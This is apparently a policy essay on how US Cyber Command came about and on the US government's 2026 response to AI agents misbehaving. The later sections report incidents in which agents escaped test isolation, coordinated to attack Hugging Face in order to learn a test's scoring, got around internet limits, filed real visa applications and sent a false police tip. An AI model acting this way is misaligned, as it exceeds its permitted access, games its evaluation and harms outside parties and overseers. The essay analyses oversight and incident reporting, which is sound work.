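The risk grows as more people gain permission to attack. Smith (2026), in *Trump Cyber Strategy Outlines Offensive Posture, Federal Network Security Push*, describes the strategy the White House published in March 2026. Its first aim is to shape adversaries' behavior with offensive and defensive operations, and it also proposes unleashing companies to "disrupt adversary networks". The Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* that such "hacking back" was illegal. The administration has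 since moved to let vetted companies conduct government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups. The Cipher Brief warns that the government could lose control of escalation if companies carry out attacks. It recommends limiting companies to building tools and defending networks.

Oversight is difficult because the rules are secret. Under the 2018 law, the intelligence committees need not hear of qualifying operations in advance. NSPM-13 replaced a process in which other departments could raise objections for months. Supporters can fairly say that Congress made the legal change itself and that senators of both parties have received classified briefings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wished that officials could tell the public more about their successes. But briefings on successes are weak evidence that oversight works, and the public cannot learn how often the Pentagon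 now overrides an objection that would have stopped an operation in 2016.

These rules may change again. The administration planned to reexamine NSPM-13 as it carried out the March strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, which reproduces part of a Nextgov report.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The Defense Department last published an overall cyber strategy in 2023, under President Biden. It replaced the first Trump administration's 2018 strategy but kept the idea of "defend forward". Katie Sutton's office has been writing the next strategy, which officials first expected to finish in the summer of 2026.

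After the summer deadline passed, three people familiar with the plan said to expect the Pentagon's cyber strategy early the following week, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. As of early October 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. The public knows about the strategy only from officials' previews and a contractor's job advertisement, which mentions an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort.

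Sutton has given Congress three priorities: using cyber operations in every domain of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganizing the cyber force. The first would be the largest change in emphasis from the 2018 doctrine, which was mainly about stopping hostile hackers. Sutton wants commanders to plan cyberattacks alongside airstrikes, for example to cut off an enemy's data before a battle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that she told a conference in June that the strategy would also set out how the force should use artificial intelligence and work with industry.

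Officials cite recent operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples of this integration, but the Venezuelan evidence is disputed. Trump said a cyberattack had caused the power cuts during the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that experts thought cyber operations might have played a part, but that the physical attacks alone could explain the outages.

At a conference on 22 September, Sutton traced the military's present freedom to act to the authorities of 2018. The limit she described was now capacity rather than permission. She said of commanders' requests for cyber operations that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have."

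## What drove the change

In 1997 the Defense Department had nobody in charge of defending its networks. Now commanders ask Cyber Command for more operations than it can carry out. Two well-known theories of how armed forces change might explain this shift.

Barry Posen compared the French, British and German militaries between the world wars in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984). He argued that military organizations rarely make big changes on their own, because they value independence and predictable routines. In his account, civilian leaders push them to change when a foreign threat becomes alarming, often with help from unconventional officers. Stephen Rosen replied in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that civilians usually have less influence in peacetime. He thought respected senior officers bring about change by creating career paths that let young officers who practice a new kind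 of warfare rise to high rank, which can take a generation.

Cyber Command opened in May 2010, nearly 13 years after the Eligible Receiver exercise. The Air Force wanted a cyber command more than any other service did, but it failed to get the one it planned. Any explanation of Cyber Command has to account for both facts.

### Shocks and exercises

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is a Cyber Warrior* (2021) points out that early histories of military cyber operations described a series of "wake-up calls", in which intruders and test teams exposed the military's weaknesses. This account began in the 1990s among Defense Department insiders who wanted more emphasis on cyber operations. They may have been right, but they had a reason to present each intrusion as a turning point.

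Solar Sunrise sped up a decision that officials were already working on. The first task force opened 18 months after Eligible Receiver and 10 months after Solar Sunrise, which is consistent with shocks driving the change. But Slayton writes that the services' operations deputies were considering several ways to organize network defense by November 1997, before Solar Sunrise.

Other shocks had less effect. Between April 1990 and May 1991, Dutch teenagers broke into at least 34 of the department's computers and gained access to a system that managed military supplies. While American forces were preparing to fight Iraq, the teenagers offered to sell Saddam Hussein what they had obtained for $1 million, but Iraq did not accept. The department did not put anyone in charge of its networks after the break-ins. Titan Rain in 2003 was more serious than Solar Sunrise, but no new command followed it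 either.

Eligible Receiver also originated inside the Defense Department. In two earlier jobs, Kenneth Minihan, an Air Force general, had tried with little success to make senior officials take computer security seriously. After he became NSA's director in February 1996, he proposed adding a network attack to the Joint Chiefs' annual exercise. The weaknesses his team found were real, but the department learned of them this way because Minihan already believed in the problem and arranged a demonstration.

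### Whether Buckshot Yankee caused the command

Robert Gates said he preferred a single command about three weeks before NSA found the Agent.btz malware, so the breach cannot explain his preference.

The breach could still have helped turn Gates's preference into an order. In October 2008 the Bush administration had less than four months left, and Gates could not count on the next President keeping him. A new secretary might have started another review. On 12 November, 19 days after NSA alerted senior leaders to the breach, Gates put the defensive unit under Keith Alexander's control. The timing strongly suggests that the breach prompted this interim step. The evidence that it also led to the June 2009 order is weaker, because that order came seven months later and did not mention the breach.

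Slayton writes that NSA's quick response to the breach also "bolstered" its argument for bringing attack and defense together under its authority. NSA had found the program, which the defensive unit, JTF-GNO, had missed. Gates already favored a single command, so he was likely to see the breach as support for one, though officials could have concluded instead that JTF-GNO needed better sensors and more analysts.

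Obama kept Gates as defense secretary, and Gates would probably have created the command even without the breach, though perhaps later and after more argument. The breach might have mattered much more if Obama had chosen somebody else. A new secretary would still have faced some pressure to act, because the White House was also working on the problem. War on the Rocks' *Unleashing the U.S. Military’s Thinking about Cyber Power* notes that in 2008 the White House produced the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a plan to coordinate cyber policy across departments.

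This also helps explain why the shocks of 1997 and 1998 led to a task force of 24 people, while the 2008 breach led the department to speed up work on a four-star command. By then the department had separate units for attack and defense, both under Strategic Command, and a secretary who wanted to combine them. A shock seems to have the most effect when officials already have a plan that it appears to justify.

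### A determined secretary

William Cohen signed the first task force's charter in 1998, Donald Rumsfeld ordered the 2004 reorganization, and Gates ordered the new command in 2009. This sequence seems to fit Posen's theory almost perfectly, but major new joint headquarters normally need the defense secretary's approval, so his signature would be there even if generals had come up with the whole idea.

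Better evidence is that Gates imposed the kind of outside authority over networks that the Navy had resisted in 1998. He also decided what he wanted before a crisis could force a decision.

A determined secretary can explain why the department acted, but not why it put attack and defense under a single command. Rumsfeld was at least as forceful as Gates and also believed that the networks needed military commanders, yet the department separated attack from defense under him.

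Civilian leaders without the secretary's power achieved much less. In January 1998 the department's chief information officer, an assistant secretary, launched a program to coordinate network security across the department. It had approval for at least 30 people, but by 2001 it had never filled more than 16 posts at once. The Joint Staff, the services and the agencies were told to supply staff, but nobody could make them. Slayton reports that some officials told congressional auditors they would rather manage their own security. This failure is good evidence that the change needed a secretary willing to overrule people.

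### Alexander and the advocates before him

Posen expects civilian reformers to find allies among military mavericks. Alexander was an ally but hardly a maverick, since he ran the country's largest intelligence agency. Warner says Alexander advocated creating the command. Alexander gained a fourth star and a second job from it, so his support is not independent evidence that the command was the best solution.

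He and Minihan both directed NSA, and both could point to a dramatic demonstration that the military's networks were vulnerable. But in 1997, when Minihan was director, the services refused to let an outside agency tell them how to run their networks. Slayton quotes John Campbell, the first task force's commander, who recalled that giving the job to NSA or DISA "was a non-starter".

By 2008 NSA's director had been running the military's network attack unit for at least three years. So Alexander, the director at the time, could take over network defense as a military commander under Strategic Command, which was easier for the services to accept than orders from an intelligence agency. Alexander may have been more persuasive than Minihan, but he started from a much stronger position. Another NSA director in that position would probably have asked for the same thing.

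### Careers came after the command

Rosen's theory implies that new career paths appear first and produce the senior officers who lead the change. In this case, most of the career paths came later. The Air Force turned its communications officers, more than 3,000 people, into cyberspace officers on 30 April 2010, three weeks before Cyber Command opened. The Navy created a new corps of information specialists the same year, and the Army created a cyber branch in 2014. According to *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025), the Navy had no distinct career field for cyber operations until Congress intervened nearly a decade after that.

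The services' earlier efforts did not last. In 1995 the Air Force formed the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, with offensive and defensive missions. It decided to close the squadron in June 1998 to save money and posts, a month before the Joint Chiefs agreed to create the first joint task force. The Army set up a career field for information operations in the late 1990s and abolished it in 2006. Slayton writes that the field's specialty for generalists had too little training and gained a reputation for mediocrity.

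In *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine* (2023), Sarah White argues from the Army's experience that a new career field will not secure a change if its members are too weak, or have too few resources, to show the rest of the army that they are useful. A career field can even get in the way later, because its members have jobs to protect and their own idea of the work. The Army has changed its terms for information operations seven times in less than four decades.

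Rosen's theory works better for the Army's cyber branch. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* credits the branch to a small group of "culture entrepreneurs" inside the Army, helped by a few sympathetic senior leaders, and finds that neither a shock nor civilian pressure explains the decision. The decision was fast by the Army's standards, since the Army took almost four decades after the Air Force became independent in 1947 to create an aviation branch.

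So Rosen explains how the services began to produce cyber officers better than he explains why Cyber Command exists. The department built a headquarters first and left the services to work out the careers afterwards. That order may be partly why, in 2025, the department was still trying to fix how the services recruited, trained and kept the people the headquarters needed.

### Rivalry among the services

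The rival services more or less blocked one another from winning control of the work until a joint command was the only arrangement they could all accept.

White (2019), in *Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation*, explains why the services struggled to agree. Each service contains smaller communities, such as codebreakers, communications officers and electronic warfare specialists. Their past experience limits the options they consider for a new problem, especially when nobody above them gives clear guidance. The communities then bargain, and over time the service settles on an answer that suits its main mission and culture.

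In 2008, for example, a study group of naval officers recommended that the Navy create a community of cyber specialists with the same standing as officers who fight on ships, submarines and aircraft. The Navy rejected the recommendation. Its codebreakers thought cyber operations already belonged to their field, and its leaders saw cyberspace as only one part of a larger problem of managing information. The Air Force had similar disputes when it built its cyber career field. Its combat command would not give up electronic warfare specialists, nor would its intelligence agency give up its people. The new field drew mainly on communications officers, who were eager for higher status.

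According to Slayton's summary of White's work, the services experimented with very different approaches in the 1990s, and these became more alike after cyber operations became a major joint activity. The dates support this account. The services followed the joint decision more than they caused it. U.S. Cyber Command says they began reorganizing their cyber units in 2009, the year of Gates's order, to create headquarters that would work with the new command.

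Rivalry among the services helps explain the 13-year delay, because each could obstruct an outsider who wanted to control its networks but none could take control of all the others' networks.

The Air Force's failed bid shows that some of the other causes were not enough on their own. The service had enthusiastic leaders, a provisional headquarters and the argument that cyberspace was a domain, but it had no authority over the other services and could not offer them what NSA could. The bid is an imperfect test because the unrelated nuclear scandal damaged the plan, and without it the Air Force might have got its command. But that command could not have ordered the Navy to repair a server, so the department would still have needed a joint commander.

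The collapse of the Air Force's bid also does not explain Gates's choice, because he ordered his review three months before the Air Force stopped moving people and units to its new command. At most, the collapse may have made the other services less suspicious of a joint command.

### Pressure from Congress

Congress had little to do with the decision to create Cyber Command, because Gates acted under powers he already had. Congress's clearest effect at this stage was to delay the command's opening while the Senate considered Alexander's promotion.

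Congress became much more important later. The December 2016 law required Cyber Command to become a full combatant command, and in Warner's account it influenced Secretary James Mattis's decision to elevate the command in 2018. Obama said he strongly supported the elevation when he signed the law, so Congress was not pushing against a reluctant President. But Congress made it much harder for the next administration to change course, and its conditions on ending the dual-hat have helped keep that arrangement in place.

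### The expertise at NSA

The Defense Department built Cyber Command around NSA, the organization with the most expertise, as expected if expertise determined the outcome. But NSA's skills cannot explain why the department created the command when it did, because such skills had existed long before. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, intelligence organizations sent "tiger teams" to break into advanced computer systems, and the teams always succeeded, though computer networks were much less important to the military then.

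Expertise probably mattered more to whether the command could work. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* cites research by Max Smeets, a political scientist who has studied why most states struggle to build military cyber forces, on the range of people these forces need. They include analysts who find software flaws, developers who write malware, operators who work inside foreign networks, specialists who select targets, and linguists. A state cannot assemble such a group and teach its members to work together as quickly as it can buy computers.

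The United States already had many of these people at the NSA. Without them, the Defense Department could still have opened a headquarters in 2010, but it would have had few foreign networks to operate in.

Slayton adds that experts need to convince other people to listen to them, as well as having the skill itself. In the military, people gain status by being close to the fighting, and the services had long treated computing, communications and intelligence as support. Advocates of network operations therefore compared them to familiar kinds of combat, ran exercises that showed what an attack could do, and collected figures on the growing number of intrusions. They also put pilots and other combat officers in charge. Campbell thought the first task force needed such officers so that other commanders would find it credible, and that it could teach them the technical side afterwards.

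This strategy worked better for some specialists than for others. Attacking a network or hunting an intruder looks something like fighting, but installing software fixes, managing passwords and training users do not. In 2013 Robert Lee, who led an Air Force cyber team, wrote, "Applying vendor-issued software patches is not defense; it is maintenance." He thought maintenance might be even more important than defense, but wanted the Air Force to treat them as separate careers.

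The new organization did not entirely match the problem. In 1999 Air Force investigators studied the previous year's break-ins in which intruders had gained full control of a computer. Most had succeeded because somebody had not followed security policies or warnings, and the investigators classed only 13 percent as definitely unpreventable. Based on these findings alone, the Defense Department might have started with better training and more authority for administrators, but its first task force left much of that work to others.

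A military command can also help with maintenance, because it can order everyone to install a fix. But the Defense Department preferred a fighting organization partly because officers respect fighting more than maintenance, and partly because of how intruders were getting in.

### The idea of a domain

If the domain idea drove the change, the label should have come before the new organizations, and the services that believed in it most should have led the change. The Air Force's history gives this some support. In 1995 Major Andrew Weaver argued in an official paper that information was a realm of operations like land, sea and air. His argument helped persuade the service's leaders to form the 609th squadron that August. But they closed it three years later, although the merits of the idea had not changed.

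The joint organizations fit this explanation less well, because the first task force came years before cyberspace was labeled a domain. Many naval officers also doubted that it was one. Slayton quotes Robert Gourley, a naval intelligence officer, who compared fighting in cyberspace to walking inside a Picasso painting. The Navy still created Fleet Cyber Command after Gates told the services to support the new joint command, and it didn't have to settle whether cyberspace was a domain first.

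Recognizing a military domain does not guarantee that it will get its own command or keep one it already has, as the history of outer space shows. The military already recognized space as a domain in 2002, when the Defense Department closed Space Command and gave its work to Strategic Command. The department did not create another Space Command until 2019.

The "domain" label was probably more useful for organizing people once the Defense Department had decided to act. Small Wars Journal's *To Operationalize Cyber, Humanize the Design* agrees with Martin Libicki that calling cyberspace a warfighting domain is misleading, but concedes that doing so is an expedient way for militaries to train, organize and equip their soldiers.

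### What was necessary and what set the date

Anything like the command that opened in 2010 probably required all three of these conditions. If each service had been able to protect its own networks alone, there would have been little reason for a joint commander. If no defense secretary had been willing to overrule the services, they could have kept coordinating with one another indefinitely. Without NSA's people and access, the command might have existed, but it could have done much less, especially abroad.

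Without Buckshot Yankee, but with Gates still in office, the command would probably have been created on a different date and been harder to argue for. If the Senate had acted faster, it would have opened some months earlier. Without the domain label, officials could still have justified the command by pointing to the networks that every service shared. Alexander's influence is harder to judge because the public record contains little about what he told Gates in private. It is hard to be very confident about any of this because there was only one Cyber Command and several of the causes came together within a few months in 2008.

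Warner agrees that the outcome "was not inevitable". He thinks the government could have found other solutions, and that without the command it would probably have improvised ways to attack and defend networks. The department had already managed with improvised arrangements for more than a decade.

Warner, Cyber Command's own historian, gives a favorable account of the people who built it. He writes that the command took shape "more by design than by fortuitous chance". Gates did have a design, but he was also lucky that the Air Force's plan collapsed and that a President from the other party kept him as Secretary of Defense.

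Warner's claim that the country would be much less secure without the command is harder to accept. He supports it by imagining a United States that stopped or greatly slowed its work on military cyber forces after the mid-2000s. That is much worse than the improvised arrangements he considers likely. Those arrangements are the fairer comparison, but nobody knows how well they would have worked.

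## How the US government has responded to AI misbehavior, 2023 to 2026

When AI systems began breaking into other organizations' computers in 2026, no federal agency was specifically responsible for responding. Several agencies worked on AI safety or security, but each handled the part of the problem that resembled its existing work.

### Who was responsible before 2026

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The institute could test a company's new model only if the company agreed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its researchers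 could study whether a model might escape its operator's control, but they could not require a company to explain such an escape after it happened.

NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023, mainly to protect American AI systems from foreign spies and hackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, CISA could help the hospital, as it would after any other break-in, but it could not order the developer to shut down the AI system.

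The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which opened in 2022, helps the armed forces adopt AI. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, required designers of autonomous weapons to reduce the chance of unintended attacks. This was probably the clearest federal rule on unintended behavior by machines, but it covered only the military's own weapons.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST add AI to the government's existing methods for responding to incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST was therefore already working on AI misbehavior two months before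 the first major incident, but its job was to write guidance for other organizations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The company announced the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents, AI systems that can act without a person directing each step, had probably carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment.

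OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

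If METR is right, the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had given them, but in a way that nobody had approved. This makes the case different from ordinary hacking, in which a person wants to break in, and from a simple malfunction, because the agents were working effectively at the task.

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A developer can usually see what its agents are doing better than anyone else can, but OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended.

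The detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The two groups could give a more independent view than OpenAI, but neither could legally force it to hand over records. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his own investigation of OpenAI in September.

### The incidents that followed

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Turkey's Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

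Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Probing means testing a system for ways in, so it does not necessarily mean that the agents got in. Within hours, OpenAI paused training of its latest models.

News agencies gave different reasons for the pause. The Associated Press linked it to the probing of government sites. Press Trust of India, reporting on OpenAI's account, attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

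*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes further incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

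Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay.

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. In some cases the companies may have been hiding what they knew, but in Philadelphia most of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything. A rule that companies must report an incident within three days of discovering it would have made little difference there. To disclose it sooner, Anthropic would have had to watch its models more closely while they were running.

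### The FTC and the Justice Department

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have been the original reason for it.

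The FTC can demand documents and take a company to court, which NIST cannot do, but its power mainly covers unfair or deceptive business practices. It would have a fairly straightforward case against a company that told customers its agents could not leave a test environment when it knew they could. It would be harder to apply consumer law to a company that had made no such claim but whose agent wasted a police department's time.

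Criminal law is even harder to apply. Prosecutors in hacking cases generally have to show that a person meant to gain access without permission, and no one at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

The Justice Department's new AI task force, announced on 5 November, will probably do little about AI misbehavior. Its founding memo is aimed at misuse by foreign governments, criminal organizations, fraudsters and other lawbreakers, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will coordinate investigations across the department and develop guidance on prosecutions. That could help against a criminal who uses an AI agent to rob a bank, but the memo's stated aim does not cover an agent that nobody told to do anything wrong.

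### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, signed an agreement with him. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said each company would first review its own risks. Outside auditors and evaluators would then examine its work, and its board would independently review their reports. Zuckerberg called the accord a start rather than everything the companies would do.

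Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue a company for breaking it. He has resisted stricter rules because he thinks they would hold the country back in its competition with China. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for tighter regulation than the government settled for.

The signatories set deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and is to announce a process for preventing models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". The companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by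 then.

Of the accord's promises, the one about unexpected access most directly concerns the events of the summer. How much the audits achieve will depend on details the White House has not settled in public. The companies choose and hire their own auditors, as they do for financial audits. But financial auditors check books against rules that took decades to develop, and AI auditors have no comparable rules for judging whether an agent will stay within its instructions.

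The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told the public that auditors had approved its controls, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October, five days after the accord. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), he had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had signed an order on 29 September to rename it. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, but the administration uses it for AI in general.

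Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

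Clayton said the task force had 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. It must also review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities". That limits the task force to asking agencies to use the powers they already have. An agency that cannot inspect a developer's records now still won't be able to unless Congress acts.

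The task force took a firm tone with the companies before its first formal meeting. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders as warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections, though they did not say what the penalty would be.

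The task force adopted a charter and divided up its work at its first formal meeting on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also run a working group on the accord. If the 120 days began at this meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.

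The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability", which is the closest of the three to AI misbehavior. The White House said the members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Michael's committee matters most for AI misbehavior because it is supposed to develop ways for developers to warn the government early, and notify it regularly, about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a user's attempt to trick a model into ignoring its rules, so the list mixes misuse with misbehavior. Michael's Pentagon office has technical knowledge and contacts with the companies, but no general power over how they test their products. By the task force's meeting on 12 November, he was reporting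 progress on national standards for developers' safety reports.

Ferguson's position is more delicate because his agency is investigating some of the companies that the task force needs to cooperate with. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, so a company that reports an incident to Michael's committee may reasonably wonder whether Ferguson's investigators will read the report. The task force has discussed encouraging banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. Developers might want similar protection when they report their own agents' behavior. But developers are often partly to blame for these incidents, and full protection would remove one reason to prevent them.

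### A name for the problem

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published the government's first detailed guidance on AI agents that act without instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. The centers at NIST and NSA began in 2023 and now have new names that use "super intelligence".

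The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and thereby compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An event can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

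An AI system causes a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system. The two can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face, where the agents exceeded the limits set by their operator and attacked another company's computers. On a plain reading, the visa applications were a control incident but barely a cybersecurity incident, because the model used a public form and damaged no system.

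The word "uninstructed" matters because it affects what investigators would examine. If a criminal hid a message on a web page telling any visiting agent to apply for a visa, and an agent obeyed, the agencies would not treat this primarily as a control incident, because a hostile person gave the instruction. Investigators would look for the criminal and ask why the agent was so easy to fool. If the agent found the government's website by itself, they would look at how the developer had trained it and limited its access.

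This distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to apply at first. An investigator who finds 20 strange visa applications cannot tell from the forms alone whether somebody planted an instruction. Finding out requires the developer's records of what the agent read and did, so the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence. Several of their other recommendations address what went wrong in the summer. The agencies say companies should give agents no more access than a task requires, keep them from communicating outside intended channels, and be able to stop them quickly. Companies should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls, and check that containment works before restarting an agent.

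The last three practices cover telling affected parties, the government and the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and should voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and NSA. A company could therefore have a legal duty to report the break-in but no federal duty to report the behavior that led to it.

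Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the events of 2026 support his concern. The Philadelphia police could not investigate the false tip as an AI incident until Anthropic told them it was one.

Hoefer sees more promise in the reports themselves. He argues that if enough companies describe incidents and near-misses in the same terms, officials can learn which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. He recognizes that a frank report is also useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the company. NIST plans to keep working on the subject. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions to its main incident-response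 guide.

### What NSA and Cyber Command are buying

The military and intelligence agencies have also been spending more on AI, but mostly for purposes other than dealing with AI misbehavior. Cyber Command requested $5 million for a program called "AI for Cyber Operations" for fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. According to budget documents quoted in Matishak (2026), *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, the command wants AI that helps its operators process large amounts of data, identify malicious activity and respond faster than people could alone.

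This money is for using AI. Some of it could help defend against an enemy's AI, since a tool that detects intruders may work whether the intruder is a person or a program. The tool might even detect an American agent that had escaped its developers' control and got into a military network. But the stated purpose is not to find out why developers lose control of such agents or to prevent it.

The command's own use of AI is also rather disorganized. Officials told Matishak that pilot programs were scattered across the command, and one said everyone was doing their own "home brew" version. In September 2026 the command named Ronzelle Green, a former intelligence official, as its chief AI officer. Several people said he should bring these efforts together.

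NSA's reorganization includes a new AI center, along with centers for China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). NSA expected to begin the changes in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who now sits on OpenAI's board, said the overhaul was probably needed because of faster cyberattacks and competition with China.

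The published descriptions suggest that the AI center is mainly for using AI and competing with other countries that use it. They do not list dealing with American systems that misbehave among its duties. NSA's clearest role in dealing with those systems is through its older security center, which helped write the October guidance and is one of the places where companies can send reports.

### Congress after the election

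Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They are likely to ask for more than voluntary reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups have signaled that they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Her Republican coauthor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

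House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what happened and advise Congress. A caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it would depend on people being willing to talk.

A special committee on AI would have more power, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own responsibilities. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, said in October that he had not ruled one out. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position on the idea.

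The defense authorization act for 2027 could have been a quicker route, since Congress passes one every year and often adds unrelated measures to it. But in mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a text, and military spending and Iran remained the main obstacles, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defense budget together.

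The main campaign to add AI provisions to the act concerned exports of advanced chips to China. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions, which would affect who can build powerful AI systems but not what those systems do once they are running.

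## Whether AI misbehavior could follow the same path

At the end of 2026, the federal government handles AI misbehavior much as the Defense Department handled attacks on its networks in early 1998. Several agencies each do part of the work. The Super Intelligence Force can coordinate them but cannot give them new powers. One large difference is that the Defense Department owned the networks it was trying to protect, whereas private companies own the AI systems that misbehave.

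### Reasoning from a single case

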